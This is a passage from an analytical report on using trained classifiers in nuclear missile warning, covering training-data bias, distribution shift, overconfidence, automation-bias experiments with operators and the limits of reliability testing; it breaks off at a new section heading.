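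No public document gives the overlap for the American system. Colonel Robert Davis, then responsible for buying the Space Force's warning satellites, said in AFA's panel discussion *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025) that the low-orbit and medium-orbit systems were mostly independent by design. Both send messages in defined formats to the ground, where he counted three fusion engines, including FORGE, that combine the data. This separation should keep some faults that arise in orbit from spreading, but an error in the ground software could still affect both systems. Both also use infrared, so agreement between them is not dual phenomenology.

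Training can create an overlap between two programs that share no code. Developers need labels for their infrared examples, and radar confirmation is an obvious source. If they labeled as false every infrared track that the radar did not confirm, the infrared classifier would learn to reject the kinds of missile that the radar tends to miss. There is no public evidence that American developers do this, but a reviewer could find out by asking where the labels came from.

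### What the training examples leave out

There are no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so software that assesses one has to be trained on data from tests, regional wars and simulations. The resulting bias consists of systematically different errors on launches that are physically alike, because the software's developers had more or better examples of some than of others.

Suppose, for example, that three launch sites account for 90% of the real launches in an archive but only 10% of the false tracks. A classifier that uses location will multiply the odds that a track is real by nine if it comes from one of those sites, and divide them by nine if it comes from anywhere else. If the track's speed, climb and brightness leave the odds even, it will score 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. This is sensible for everyday traffic. But a submarine can attack from a patch of ocean where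 nobody has recorded a launch, and the classifier would be most likely to miss that missile.

The real archive is probably lopsided in this way. Shafran attributes the centre's recent workload to the war in Ukraine, Iranian salvos against Israel, attacks on Red Sea shipping and the American operation Epic Fury. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, who commanded the Space Force's missile-warning units, told the AFA panel that Iran fired mostly older types of missile, in greater numbers and with different timing. Developers therefore have many recordings of regional missiles from a handful of countries. Their recordings of intercontinental missiles must come from tests and space launches, since nobody has fired one in war.

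Simulation can fill some of the gaps, but only with what its designers already believe. Radar researchers study the shift from simulated to measured data as a separate problem. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a collection that pairs measured radar images from ten target classes with careful simulations of the same images, so researchers can see how the two differ. Nobody can build such pairs for a nuclear attack because there are no measured data for one.

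Simulated attacks also reflect their writers' assumptions about the enemy's intentions. If the writers, like Petrov, expected a massive strike, a classifier trained on their scenarios would have correctly given the 1983 report of five missiles a low threat score. It would also give a low score to a real attack with five missiles. If the writers instead made every launch from a certain country hostile, the classifier could learn to infer hostile intent from the country alone. An engineer who inspected only the software would not find either assumption written there.

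Wrong labels can also cause errors. Sodders writes that operational data logs informed the false-track filter's algorithms. If each track's label came from the crew's decision, a real missile that the crew had wrongly dismissed would be recorded as a false track, and a filter that also dismissed it would appear to be correct. The claim that the filter discarded no real event would then cover only events the crew had recognised as real.

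Official categories can also mislead developers. The instruction that Hayes quotes defines a false report as a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release. An event can fail those criteria and still be a missile, so a developer who used "false report" to mean "not a missile" could train the classifier to reject real missiles. The instruction also requires units to note the causes of known typing errors in a daily report. Developers could use these reports to correct some labels if they had access to them.

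### When the data change

Even a well-labelled archive goes out of date, because changes in the missiles, the surroundings or the sensors can cause distribution shift. In a September 2026 solicitation quoted by Peck, the Pentagon acknowledged that existing tools struggle to "track emerging threats, and keep threat models current".

The sensors are changing more predictably. Recordings from the retired Defense Support Program satellites may not match what newer sensors produce. Colonel Alexander Rasmussen of the Space Development Agency told the AFA panel that a low-orbit satellite should serve for about five years, with new capability launched every two. Each change can alter the viewing angle, the distance and the amount of background in each pixel. Detectors also become less sensitive or noisier with age. An archive that covers only a few years may contain no example of a rare alignment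 of Sun, cloud and satellite like the one in 1983.

There are no public experiments on missile-warning data, but a recent radar experiment shows how large the effect of such changes can be. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image-recognition network to identify vehicles in synthetic aperture radar pictures, which a moving radar builds up from many echoes. The pictures came from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection covering 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of surroundings. *ATRNet-STAR* found that the same vehicle at the same viewing angle can look clearly different in different scenes.

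Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes and tested it on three cluttered ones. He repeated this with the vehicle blacked out, and again with only the area around the vehicle visible. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 2.5%.

| What the network received | Accuracy on the training scenes | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
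| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Shaya measured accuracy on the training scenes using pictures held back from training, so the test would have looked fair. Much of that accuracy could have come from the background, which alone let the network identify the vehicle three times out of four. Removing the background from the new scenes raised accuracy by eight percentage points, but accuracy remained low, so reliance on the background explains only part of the failure. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background slightly more and reached only 16.8% accuracy on the new scenes.

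A second experiment varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, while keeping the number of training pictures fixed. Accuracy depended most on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle, averaging 57% at 15 degrees, 39% at 30 and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help.

The most worrying result for missile warning came when Shaya gave the network pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle but left a few types out. With a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised the missing types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had pictures at that angle. It labelled most of their pictures as types it had seen from that angle. Similarly, as low-orbit satellites build up recordings of common regional missiles, warning software could become more likely to label a rarely tested strategic missile as one of those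 types if the satellites have no recordings of it.

The percentages do not transfer to missile warning, because Shaya's network had to choose among 40 parked vehicles from single pictures, while a warning system follows a hot, moving point and can use its acceleration and climb. That motion depends on physics and should change less from place to place than a radar picture of a van does. But the experiment shows that excellent results on one collection can hide a dependence on that collection's surroundings or viewing angle. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) says a radar recognition system should handle unfamiliar targets, unseen imaging conditions and different sensors, among other things, and missile warning faces all three.

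### Evidence that never reached the model

Radio astronomy offers a closer parallel to the problem of lost data. Astronomers looking for signals from other civilisations repeatedly point a telescope at a star and then away from it. A signal from the star should appear only when the telescope points at it, while interference from Earth can appear throughout. In *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector*, Imran (2026) tested a neural network that received only the recordings made while the telescope pointed at the star, after the software had discarded the others.

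Imran trained the detector once and then inserted 15,000 artificial signals into real telescope recordings, in ten shapes and at five levels of brightness. He set the threshold so that about 1% of recordings without a signal would trigger the detector. It found 55% of the signals of the kind it had trained on, but one type of interference triggered it 63% of the time. The recordings that would have identified the interference were lost before the network could use them, and a confident score could not replace the missing information.

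Imran applied a simple filter afterwards as a check, comparing the two sets of recordings, but it removed false alarms and genuine detections at the same rate. This was partly because the filter averaged over time, which blurred signals that drifted in frequency. A better filter might have worked, but only because the discarded recordings still existed.

The detector also got worse at finding some signals as they grew brighter. For one familiar shape, the share it found fell from 59% to 9%. Part of the fall may be because Imran didn't rescale the recordings after adding the signals, whereas the creators of the training data did. A brightness threshold can't fail this way, because a brighter signal always passes it more easily. Operators may therefore be wrong to assume that a learned detector will at least catch the obvious cases.

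This was one detector of moderate quality, built for a public competition, and other searches use both sets of recordings. A missile classifier that receives only finished tracks is in a similar position. It can compare a track with earlier missile tracks, but it has no data on the cloud edge beside the track.

### Scores that are too confident

A classifier's scores are well calibrated if about 90% of the tracks it scores at 0.9 are real missiles, and likewise for other scores. Training does not guarantee this, so a classifier can rank tracks almost correctly by how likely they are to be missiles and still give them all scores that are too extreme. Calibration can fail when the base rate changes, as in the earlier example, so a score that is right on an ordinary day can be wrong during a barrage. It can also fail when the data contain unfamiliar clutter.

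Research on finding small targets in infrared images gives some direct evidence. *Boosting Infrared Small Target Detection via Logit-Domain Contrast and Adaptive Shape Refinement* (2026) describes persistent false alarms in which the network assigns extremely high probabilities to background interference. The researchers added a training penalty that applies only when the network is very confident that a piece of background is a target. This should reduce confident errors on the clutter in the training images, but it cannot penalise errors on clutter that those images do not contain.

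A low false-alarm rate can also produce many false detections. *From Points to Targets* (2026) reports a detector that found 98.1% of targets in a public set of infrared images, with about 1.5 false pixels per 100,000. On a sensor with a million pixels, that would be 15 false pixels in every frame. Joining detections into tracks would remove many of them, as it does with ordinary noise, but it would not remove those caused by a persistent bright feature.

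The error from overconfident scores grows when software combines them. Suppose two independent sensors each give a score of 0.99, starting from even odds, when the correct figure is 0.8. The correct odds are 4 to 1 for each sensor and 16 to 1 together. The scores instead give odds of 99 to 1 each and 9,801 to 1 together, so the error grows from a factor of about 25 to about 600. Developers can often correct scores by comparing them with known outcomes, but no such outcomes exist for a nuclear attack.

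### Deliberate deception

An adversary can also try to cause errors, either to hide a launch or to fake one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that false data could cause neural networks to make confident mistakes, and that manipulated training data could make a system learn the wrong thing. Researchers had found partial defences by then, but no complete one. No public evidence shows that anyone has deceived a trained model in a nuclear warning chain.

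A false alarm rate that engineers measured over quiet years covers accidents, such as reflections and faulty chips, and does not predict how often deliberate deception would succeed. Deception also weakens the assumption that different sensors err independently. Sunlight on a cloud does not produce a matching radar echo, but an adversary who knew that the United States wanted two kinds of evidence would have a reason to interfere with both. Physically different sensors still make that harder, provided their data do not pass through the same vulnerable software.

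Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force lieutenant general, is more concerned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that errors from manipulation or a flawed model could spread through connected systems, including intelligence and conventional military systems that feed into nuclear decisions. Access to the original measurements would help if a deception exploited a weakness in the classifier, because a person might not share that weakness. It would help much less if the deception changed what the sensor measured.

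### Could it still be better than what it replaces?

None of these faults shows that a warning system without machine learning is safer. Horowitz and colleagues point out that systems with hand-written rules often perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee. The radar that mistook the Moon for an attack had no trained classifier. Base rates and shared errors are as much a problem for the old software as for the new, and people also make mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues also argue that automation, if used properly, could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time.

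A fair comparison would therefore be between a crew using the existing software and a crew using the new software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about half a dozen people now work on each track. One operator checks its trajectory and profile, and a second experienced operator confirms the judgement. A trained filter might well help them, especially on a night with 120 ballistic missiles, but the result would also depend on whether the crew caught the filter's mistakes.

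Both arrangements would have to process the same tracks within the same time limit and leave the crew with the same number of false tracks to examine. The better one would lose fewer real missiles. If the number of false tracks differed, a filter could look better simply because its threshold was higher or lower.

The comparison would have to report familiar and unfamiliar types of launch separately, because a single average can hide a worse result on one of them. Suppose, in another invented example, that 95% of launches are of familiar types. The old arrangement misses 2% of those and 5% of the unfamiliar ones, or 2.2% overall. The new one misses 0.5% of the familiar launches and 20% of the unfamiliar ones, or 1.5% overall. It is better for theatre warning, where most launches are familiar, but four times as likely to miss a new missile. The comparison would also have to report how often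 the infrared and radar channels made the same mistake.

No public comparison shows whether the filter would miss fewer real missiles than crews working through the unfiltered list. The study behind the 80% figure measured how many false tracks the filter could remove without losing a real event, and Sodders does not report how many real missiles crews miss when they use the unfiltered list.

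## Whether operators catch the machine's errors

A filter that makes mistakes can still be safe if the crew notices them. The case for giving operators raw sensor data assumes that people who can check the data will notice when software has misjudged it. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions for decades, mostly with students in simulated control rooms. In the experiments closest to this problem, participants could open the data that contradicted a machine's wrong diagnosis. Between a fifth and three quarters of those who had not yet seen a machine misdiagnose a fault still followed its first wrong diagnosis.

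### Bias, complacency and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An operator might report a missile because the software labeled a detection "missile", or fail to report one because no alert appeared. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, as when an operator stops opening the frames after months without a visible software mistake. An operator who has lost skill may study the frames carefully but can no longer tell a plume from a reflection.

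A complacent operator needs a reason to look at the raw sensor frames, while one who has lost the skill to read them needs practice. A button that opens the frames provides neither. Bias and complacency are hard to separate in practice, though. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) traced much of both to attention. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one, and that both problems affect experts as well as novices.

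### With the data a click away

The most useful experiments gave people an aid that was usually right and the data they needed to check it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault set off the alarm, an automated aid named the cause. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings were enough for most faults. The students had trained for a full session the day before, and the researchers had warned them that the aid could fail and told them to check it.

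The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 people who had an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Another 14 people faced the same fault without an aid, and 13 of them identified it correctly. People with this training could therefore usually identify the fault from the readings when no machine had suggested a different answer.

Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it, which the researchers called "looking-but-not-seeing". The people who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, but those who missed it did not.

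They tested the idea in a second experiment with 88 students, stopping the simulation just after the wrong diagnosis to ask what each person had seen. Of the eleven who had followed the aid, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, when the flow was much lower. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway. A log showing that an operator opened the readings is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked them.

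Other experiments with versions of the same simulator produced very different error rates. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that 74% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The figure was 21% in a study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which Manzey and colleagues summarise.

| Experiment | People with an aid | Share who followed the wrong diagnosis |
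|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier failure | 44 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier failure | 44 | 5% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% |

The samples are small and the results vary widely on nearly the same task, so no single figure can serve as an estimate for a warning crew. Checking habits explain part of the variation between people. In the experiment with the 74% error rate, participants who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who missed it.

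The aids still improved results on average. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people with an aid diagnosed nearly every fault correctly when the aid was right, compared with about 91% for people working alone. Including the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, the aided groups got about 98% of the 19 faults right. On these figures, an aid would lower overall accuracy only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. But the unaided group did far better on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed, and in nuclear warning a single error of that kind could be a false alarm that reaches a president.

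An aid may do more harm when it recommends a decision than when it only organises information. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which people made command-and-control decisions with several kinds of aid. All the aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, people decided less accurately than with no aid, especially if the aid recommended a single best option. An earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder found a similar pattern among pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, some of whom followed wrong advice even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. However, the first life-support experiment found no significant difference in wrong diagnoses between an aid that only named the fault and one that also carried out the repair. A display saying "long-range missile" could plausibly bias operators more than one that highlights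 unusual measurements, but these experiments don't establish whether it does.

### Military identification tasks

Nobody has published an experiment like these with missile-warning data. The nearest military research uses pictures of aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail, with some features partly or fully hidden. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

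People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with some background, and 16% among those who knew most. These figures measure reliance, not error, since changing an answer was sometimes correct.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were aged 25 or under. Both groups did the same task. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the survey group, after adjusting for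 age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of the machine far more common than excessive trust. This figure looks too high. The paper says the analysis covered only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the totals (516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public) are close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice. If the analysis did include all of them, many of the apparent rejections came from people who kept a first answer that was already right.

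The difference in following wrong advice is more convincing, though the study cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. They also knew more about AI and were much better at the task, scoring 77% when practicing against the public's 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. The statistical adjustment accounts for measured differences like these, but not for motivation or nationality. Still, the result suggests that experiments on the general public overstate how readily trained military staff follow wrong advice.

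### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. In April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for identifying friendly aircraft. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

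According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident, the battery crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have supplied. Their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on false alarms.

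The crew did check the machine's output, but they would have expected silence from both an enemy missile and a friendly aircraft whose transponder had failed, so the silence did little to help them tell which it was. A link to another unit tracking the returning aircraft would have been much more useful. The radar's measurements of speed and height might also have raised doubts, but only if someone on the crew could interpret them within the minute.

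The Patriot classified targets by preset criteria, not a trained model. The case is still relevant to learned classifiers because the crew was given a definite label, had only a weak way to check it and faced a threat to their own lives. A strategic warning crew usually has more time and a second kind of sensor. A theatre crew warning troops of a short-range missile may be in a situation closer to the Patriot crew's.

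### What discourages a proper check

Time pressure makes people rely more on advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In their nine-country experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. The increase was about 3.5 percentage points for AI advice and four points for human advice. An officer short of time might therefore defer as readily to a colleague who had accepted the software's label as to the software itself.

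People in the life-support simulation also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. Those with an aid completed about 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complicated ones. On the complicated faults, people whose aid also carried out repairs were the most likely to skip steps. Comparing frames from two satellites with a radar track would be a complicated check, and in a busy period a crew would have to do it while other tracks were waiting.

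Displaying the software's confidence may help people decide where to look, but it can also make them check confident predictions less carefully. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when an AI prediction was confident. They still gave the predictions too little weight in their final answers, mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was. The best arrangement in that experiment was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

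That arrangement would be dangerous in nuclear warning. Distribution shift can cause a classifier to give wrong answers with high confidence, so the crew would never examine some of the errors they most needed to catch.

Telling operators how well software has been tested can affect them much as a score does. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. In the experiment, advice from the "extensively tested" source was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless take the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets' behaviour would be sensible if the description were accurate. A warning crew told that a filter had discarded no real event in 100,000 tracks would have good reason to relax, unless they also knew that few of those tracks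 were real events or that the real ones were unlike today's missiles.

Responsibility for the outcome probably makes people more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. The four studies without bias all used experts doing tasks from their own field, while five of the nine with bias used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. The experts had both responsibility and expertise, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

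Responsibility can also push people towards the wrong decision. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer might therefore prefer holding back a doubtful warning to sending one that could be false. If the rules required crews to release whatever the software flagged, they would have an incentive to send doubtful warnings, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote the rules.

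### Practising on failures

Warning people that a machine can fail is much less effective than letting them see it fail. Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants that the aid might fail, but only half of them saw it miss two faults during training. When the alarm later failed to sound for a real fault, 80% of those who had only received the warning missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had also seen the aid fail in training. The next time a fault triggered no alarm, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group had apparently learned much the same lesson from a single failure during the test.

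Practice with missing alarms did not make people better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. The researchers also describe an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor the system more closely when the alarm was silent. Participants judged the reliability of the alarm and the diagnosis separately, as if they came from different machines. This was reasonable, but it left them vulnerable to whichever failure they had not practised.

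In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a single wrong diagnosis by the machine at the start of the session cut the later error rate from 20% to 5%. People's trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but in the longer sessions they kept checking carefully even after that. Two years earlier, Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The later result is consistent with that conclusion, because some people still made the error, but the reduction was large. We don't know whether it would last for months.

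Exercises for a warning crew would have to include both false tracks that the classifier labels as missiles and real missiles that it scores low. Practising only on the first kind could teach a crew to doubt alerts without teaching them to look at what the classifier has rejected. The exercises should also run on separate equipment, because in November 1979 a test scenario appeared as an attack on NORAD's live displays.

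Practice also matters for keeping skills. At the end of their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aids away. People who had used one could still diagnose faults as accurately as before, and did so faster. But those whose aid had also carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping the system stable by hand, while the other aided groups had improved. Participants may have kept their diagnostic skill because they had continued to check the aid's diagnoses. If so, a crew that regularly opens frames could keep its ability to read them even with a good filter, while a crew that only approves labels might lose it. The experiment lasted only a few hours, and the researchers acknowledge that it may underestimate losses that build up over months or years.

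### After too many false alarms

Operators can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and substituted their own wrong judgement. The Patriot crew, by contrast, killed people by mistake because they believed a wrong label. A general instruction to be sceptical of the machine would have helped them but not the Vincennes crew.

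*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) reports that false alarms commonly lead people to stop using an automated system, and that designers often cause the problem by setting the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. Missile warning is especially prone to this. With 1,200 false tracks for each real one, about 12 of every 13 tracks that a 99% accurate classifier labelled as missiles would be false. An operator who dismissed them all without looking would usually be right but would occasionally dismiss a real missile.

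Only about one in 119,000 of the tracks that the same classifier labels as false would be a real missile. A crew could work for years without seeing it wrongly reject one, and such a record encourages complacency. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. Crews using this classifier would develop too little compliance and too much reliance, and either habit would make a real missile easier to miss.

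Professionals can be bad at combining a machine's judgement with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both drew on overlapping information. A warning operator who reads the same infrared frames as the classifier could also treat its output as independent. Glare on a cloud might look like a plume to both, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between infrared and radar. The radiologists improved when they received contextual information that the AI lacked. In a warning centre, that might be notice of a planned test launch.

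### From students to warning crews

Laboratory experiments can show that a kind of error exists and which conditions make it more or less common, but not how often a crew at Buckley would make it. Warning operators train for their job, work in teams and know that a false report could have terrible consequences, which should make them more careful than a student earning €70 in an experiment. The evidence from experts doing familiar tasks supports this.

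Other differences point the opposite way. The students encountered a wrong diagnosis within hours, while a crew may go years without a serious error. Teams offer less protection than their size suggests, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. A second operator who confirms a track adds little if both operators saw the label before looking at the data. No public experiment has tested a missile-warning crew using a learned classifier with access to the image frames, so the direction of the overall difference is uncertain.

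### Is access to the data a real check?

Supporters of access can point out that in the first life-support experiment 24 of the 42 people with an aid rejected the wrong diagnosis, and in the second 77 of 88 did. Without the readings, they could not have known that this diagnosis, unlike the earlier ones, was wrong. The direct sensor reports in November 1979 served the same purpose. On this view, raw data is a necessary check even if people sometimes fail to use it well.

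The opposing view is that raw data gives only the appearance of a check if nobody reads it or can read it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The 11 people who opened every reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis are strong evidence for this concern. A button that opens the frames could do harm if officials cited it as proof of human control but gave the crew no time to press it.

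The experiments suggest that operators with access to the raw data can catch the machine's errors but often don't. Removing access would make some errors impossible to catch, so poor checking is a reason to improve how crews use the data, not to withhold it. But the number of operators allowed to open the frames is almost no guide to how many errors they will find. That depends on whether they have time, can interpret what they see, and have practised on cases where the software was wrong.

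Whether operators catch the machine's errors may also depend on what they see first. The 13 out of 14 people who identified the difficult fault had no machine's answer in mind when they opened the readings. A crew could reproduce that by having one operator judge the frames before seeing the classifier's label. In the aircraft experiments, people committed to an answer before receiving advice, and relatively few then switched to a wrong one, but the tasks are too different to attribute this to the order. Reading frames without the label would take too long for thousands of tracks, but a crew might manage it for the few that could lead to an attack warning.

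## What testing can and cannot show

Crews will miss some of the software's errors, so engineers need to find as many as they can before it enters service. They can test a trained model without understanding its reasoning, by giving it inputs with known answers and counting its mistakes. Such tests can show that a filter seldom misses a common type of missile, but no practical test can show that a warning system will report a false attack less than once a century.

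### How much a clean record proves

Suppose software misses a fraction *p* of launches, and each launch is an independent trial. The chance that it handles *n* launches without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If software detects all *n* launches in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 launches and no misses, testers can support a claim that it misses fewer than 0.1% of launches. With one miss in the 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

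*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% typically means that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It is easy to misread this as a 95% chance that the tested software is better than the bound. To work out that chance, a tester has to judge beforehand how likely the various failure rates are, and then update the judgement with Bayes' rule.

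If software caught all 7,700 missile events in the Missile Warning Center's two-year count, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 0.04%. That is a strong result for regional missiles, which make up most of the total. If only 60 of the launches were intercontinental, the bound for those would be about 5%.

For false attack warnings, testers count years instead of launches. If false warnings occur at random, averaging one a century, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*T*/100). This falls to 5% when *T* is about 300, so it takes about 300 years with no false warnings to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a century. Even if the United States had had no false warnings since 1970, when the first Defense Support Program satellites went up, that record would support only a claim of fewer than one false warning every 19 years.

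Conditions would also have to stay the same for all 300 years. Low-orbit satellites last about five years, so that period would span 60 generations of them. GAO found that the Space Development Agency orders each new batch regardless of how the last one performs. Running 60 copies of the software side by side would not shorten the wait, because they would all process the same data and make the same mistakes.

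### Failures that come in runs

The 3/*n* rule assumes that one miss does not make another more likely. Missile barrages break this assumption because the missiles may all be of one type, fired from one region under the same sky conditions, so software that misses one will probably miss others. If 3,000 launches came in 30 barrages of 100 nearly identical missiles, the evidence would be closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000, and the upper bound on the miss rate would be closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

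Salako and Zhao model failures that aren't independent by adding one number, the chance that one failure is followed by another. Suppose software misses 1% of launches overall, but the misses come in runs that average 100, perhaps whenever someone fires a new type of missile. In their model, the software would have about a 73% chance of missing none of 3,000 launches. If misses were independent, the chance would be less than one in ten trillion. They warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". They propose that assessors state how much they doubt the assumption, then calculate the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that doubt.

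### Butler and Finelli's argument

The best-known case against proving safety by testing comes from two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a chance of failure of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

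Some engineers had hoped to shorten testing by using a "reliability growth model", which projects how the failure rate will fall as they fix more bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages of repair. According to the fitted trend, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

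Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. If each version failed independently about once in 100,000 hours, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run the system for a century and probably see none. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that the paper describes, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

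Infrared and radar channels raise the same problem. The earlier example gave a joint false-alarm rate of one in 100 million if the channels are independent. To confirm that rate, testers would need about 300 million independent trials without a joint false alarm. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that redundant software channels fail independently. The assumption is more plausible for the sensors because they rely on different physics, but any software the channels share can still cause both to fail together.

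Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive an input and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. Missile warning partly fits this exception, since launches are occasional and a computer can replay a ten-minute recording in seconds. But the calculation requires an endless supply of new inputs, and recorded launches are limited.

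Later writers have argued about how far to take this. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, objected to statistical testing more generally and pointed to nearly 30 years of good service from aircraft software written to a strict development standard. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agreed that nobody can demonstrate extreme reliability before a system enters service, but replied that the 30-year record is itself a loose statistical argument and that many safety systems have more modest targets. The main protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because other protections, including a hard-wired one, backed it up. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence.

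Littlewood and Strigini make the stronger case in this exchange, and their example suggests a sensible target for machine learning in the warning chain. A false-track filter might need a miss rate of only one in 1,000 if radar reports reach the command centres without passing through it. Testers could support that figure for common missiles, though less easily than for a reactor's protection system. The missiles in a barrage may be seconds apart, so one outcome could affect the next, whereas demands on a reactor's protection system may come a year apart and their outcomes should be independent.

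### Replaying the archive

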